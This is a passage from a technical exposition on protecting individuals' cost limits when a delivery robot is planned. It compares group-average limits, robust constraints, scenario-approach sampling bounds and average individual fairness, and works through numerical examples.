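The designer can test that assumption without learning any individual's average precisely. Suppose 5% of the 2,000 residents of a corridor wake on a typical night. About five residents will wake on both of two given nights if everyone has a 5% chance each night, independently of other nights, but 100 will if the same residents wake every night. Two answers from each resident are enough to distinguish these cases, but far too few to estimate anyone's own risk. If only one resident wakes every night, however, the count rises from about five to about six, which could easily be chance.

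If a group turns out to be mixed, the designer can look for a feature that separates its members and split the group by that feature. The designer should then use new answers to check whether the difference persists, because with enough candidate features, some will separate residents who happened to have bad nights from those who happened to have good ones.

Another approach is to plan for every cost function a person might plausibly have. Zhang and colleagues describe an underwater drone whose energy use depends on salinity, temperature and currents that nobody can measure in advance, so they impose the battery limit for every possible combination. Similarly, a designer who knows only that a resident hears between 20% and 60% of trips can impose the limit for every share in that range. The 60% case is the strictest, so one constraint covers the whole range. This protects the resident whatever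 the true share is, but the robot gives up some trips that would have been harmless. If everyone's range is very wide, there may be no policy that satisfies all the limits.

### What grouping does for the problems of large numbers

The argument for grouping is that there is too little data about each person, that personal limits leave too little slack, and that thousands of constraints take too much computation.

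Grouping residents often reduces the data needed. With one interview a day, learning the average cost in each of five corridors to within 0.05 takes about 5,300 days, or 14.5 years, while learning all 10,000 residents' own costs takes 25.8 million days. With grouping, however, the designer learns only the average cost to each corridor's residents, not each resident's own cost.

A designer can combine pooled and individual answers, as described earlier, and still give each person their own limit, with a margin for individual differences. If the limit instead applies to the group's average, knowing for certain that one resident suffers badly may change nothing, because the average can still be acceptable.

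The second claim is also true in a sense, because a group limit leaves at least as much slack as the personal limits it replaces. With personal limits, the minimax formula for slack uses whichever weights on people give the least slack, while a group average fixes every weight at 1/m. But any extra slack comes from allowing somebody's personal limit to be exceeded.

The earlier building has one resident on the first corridor and 25 on each of the other four. If each resident's limit is 1.9 trips, no policy can satisfy all 101 residents, because the robot makes ten trips and the five corridors have room for only 5 × 1.9 = 9.5. If the designer replaces the personal limits with a limit of 1.9 on the average across residents, the robot can make all ten trips past the lone resident, for an average of 10/101, or about 0.1. The problem now seems easy, with a slack of 1.8.

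The group limit even rules out the fairest compromise. If the robot uses each corridor twice, everyone is 0.1 over their personal limit, but the average is 2, which breaks the group limit. To meet the group limit, the robot must pass the lone resident at least 2.42 times a day. A constraint meant to protect people therefore forces the robot to exceed one person's limit by at least 0.52, when no one needed to bear more than 0.1. Averaging doesn't remove any harm, and the designer no longer gets a warning that the personal limits conflict.

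The third claim is weakest when limits apply to expected costs, since an ordinary solver can handle the robot's 10,000 personal rows in about a minute. Grouping helps more when limits must hold in every run or when a neural network must predict every cost. In both cases, merging people with the same costs gives the full benefit of grouping without weakening anyone's protection. Merging people with different costs also shrinks the problem but changes what the designer promises.

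### Sampling people instead

Instead of averaging people's costs, a designer can draw N residents at random and find the best policy that satisfies only those residents' personal limits. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) introduced this method, called the scenario approach, for problems with uncertain constraints. It bounds the share of the remaining residents who may be over their limits.

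The argument uses a property of convex problems. With d free dimensions, at most d constraints determine the solution, and removing any single one of the others changes nothing. Suppose a particular set of d sampled people determines a policy that breaks the limits of more than a share v of the population. For this to be the final policy, the other N − d sampled people must all happen to be within their limits, which has a probability below (1 − v)^(N−d). There are "N choose d" possible sets of d people, so by the union bound the probability of ending up with such a policy is at most

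(N choose d) · (1 − v)^(N−d).

Since the second factor shrinks exponentially as N grows, it eventually outweighs the first. The size of the whole population appears nowhere.

Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replace this bound with a smaller one that no proof can improve in general. They show that the probability is at most that of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability v. For problems in which exactly d constraints always determine the solution, the two probabilities are equal. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simpler formula that is always sufficient, where δ is the probability of failure:

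N ≥ (2/v) · (log(1/δ) + d).

If the robot uses the same rules on every trip, its occupancy measure has SA = 100 entries. The 20 flow equations leave d = 80 free dimensions. To protect all but 5% of people with 99.9% confidence, the formula requires 40 × (6.9 + 80), or about 3,480 people.

*On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* (de Farias and Van Roy, 2004) studies linear programs with too many constraints to solve in full. Its bound covers every policy that satisfies the sampled constraints, not only the best one, so it still applies if the planner stops early or chooses among those policies for some other reason. However, it requires a much larger sample.

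| Bound | People to sample (d = 80, 5% left out, 99.9% confidence) | Policies it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting argument above | about 9,100 | The best policy for the sample |
| Campi and colleagues' simple formula | about 3,480 | The best policy for the sample |
| Campi and Garatti's coin-toss formula | about 2,200 | The best policy for the sample |
| de Farias and Van Roy | about 35,700 | Every policy that satisfies the sampled limits |

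The smallest of these samples has 2,200 people, whether the population is a building of 10,000 residents or a city of ten million. In the building, it reduces the number of constraints to less than a quarter. But if the robot's rules may vary with the trip number, there are 800 free dimensions, and even the coin-toss formula gives a sample of nearly 18,000 people. That is more people than live in the building, so it is simpler to include everyone there.

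The designer may be able to replace d with a smaller number. Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2012), in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*, show that fewer samples are enough when the constraints leave some directions free. If residents care only about how many trips the robot makes through each corridor, all their costs depend on five numbers, and the simple formula with d = 5 requires about 480 people. The designer can also judge the result afterwards. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) base the guarantee on how few sampled constraints determine the solution, and their method also covers non-convex problems.

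When the designer can't check everyone, sampling greatly reduces the number of people to interview, because only people in the sample have to provide data. The guarantee also covers newcomers drawn from the same population. If the designer already knows everyone's costs, they have little reason to stop at a sample, because constraint generation can find and add any limit that the policy breaks.

### Who is left out of the sample

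A promise to protect all but 5% of people may leave 500 of 10,000 residents over their limits, or 500,000 people in a city of ten million. Campi and colleagues' simple formula could guarantee that everyone in a building of 10,000 is protected, but it would need a sample of about 1.7 million, so the designer would do better to impose all 10,000 limits.

The 5% left out tend to be people with unusual needs. De Farias and Van Roy explain sampling geometrically: after enough draws, almost every constraint lies close to one in the sample. Residents with common needs are therefore safe even if they are never drawn, because the sample includes people like them. A resident whose needs nobody shares is safe only if they are drawn themselves, and 2,200 random draws from 10,000 people have an 80% chance of missing them. If ten residents share a rare condition, there is still an 11% chance that the sample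 contains none of them. Drawing a new sample every day wouldn't spread the risk evenly, since the resident with unique needs would be missing on about 80% of days.

The guarantee also limits how many people are over their limit, but not by how much. In the building of 101 residents, 20 random draws have an 82% chance of missing the lone resident on the first corridor. If they do, the robot makes all ten trips past that person and disturbs nobody else. Over 99% of residents are still within their limits, so the policy meets the guarantee of protecting 95%. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* bounds the size of the largest violation as well as how common violations are.

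A designer who knows which residents are vulnerable can draw them more often. The 5% then refers to a share of the draw probability instead of a share of the people. Suppose 200 residents have medical reasons for a strict limit, and half of all draws come from this list. Each then has a 0.25% chance of being picked on any draw, so at most 20 can be left out, whereas uniform sampling could leave out all 200. The designer can protect them more safely by imposing all 200 limits and sampling only from the other residents. The guarantee remains valid, and protection for those on the list no longer depends on chance, though it still does for residents whose vulnerability the designer doesn't know about.

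Extra reward from enforcing limits for only a sample of people needs the same scrutiny as extra reward from a group limit. Any gain over the best policy that meets everyone's limits comes from exceeding the limits of people outside the sample.

### Average individual fairness

Kearns and colleagues apply a similar idea to classification. They argue that guarantees about group averages give individuals very little protection, and that earlier definitions of fairness for individuals need strong assumptions. Because one person often faces many decisions, such as applications to several schools or years of targeted advertising, they define a person's error rate as the share of these decisions that the system gets wrong. The system satisfies average individual fairness if this rate is within α of a common level for all but a share β of people.

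The training problem has a constraint for every sampled person. An auditor puts weights on people whose error rates are too high or too low, and a learner finds the best classifiers for those weights. The auditor updates the weights multiplicatively under a shared cap, the same method that keeps the growth logarithmic in the pricing algorithms described earlier. With α and the optimisation error both at 0.05, the prescribed number of rounds rises only about 65%, from about 22 million to 37 million, when the number of people grows fiftyfold from 200 to 10,000.

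With high probability, every person in the training sample has an error rate over the training tasks within 3α of the common level. For new people and new tasks, the rate is within 6α of that level for all but a share 2β of people. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.025, that means within six percentage points for 95% of people. As in the scenario approach, nobody outside the sample can know in advance whether they belong to the 95%.

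The method needs a lot of data. The number of sampled people must grow in proportion to the number of tasks and to 1/(α²β²), so halving the share left out requires four times as many people. The number of tasks needed grows only as roughly the square of the logarithm of the number of people, but it also grows as the fourth power of 1/α. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset in their experiment is too small for their theoretical guarantees to apply.

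That experiment used census data on 200 neighbourhoods, 50 prediction tasks and 20 features. Over 1,000 rounds, the algorithm approached the lowest error it could achieve at each permitted level of unfairness. Stricter constraints brought individual error rates closer together and raised the average error. The algorithm did considerably better than mixing an accurate classifier with random guesses. On 200 new neighbourhoods and 25 new tasks, error and unfairness were both higher, but the trade-off between them had the same shape.

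A designer applying this to the delivery robot would have to promise each person a limit instead of equality. Average individual fairness is always achievable, because random guessing gives everyone an error rate of one half. It can therefore require the system to make more mistakes about some people without making fewer about anyone else. Personal limits never require this, but they may be impossible to satisfy together. The experiment also provides little evidence about single persons, because each "individual" in it was a whole neighbourhood and the data were averaged over its residents.
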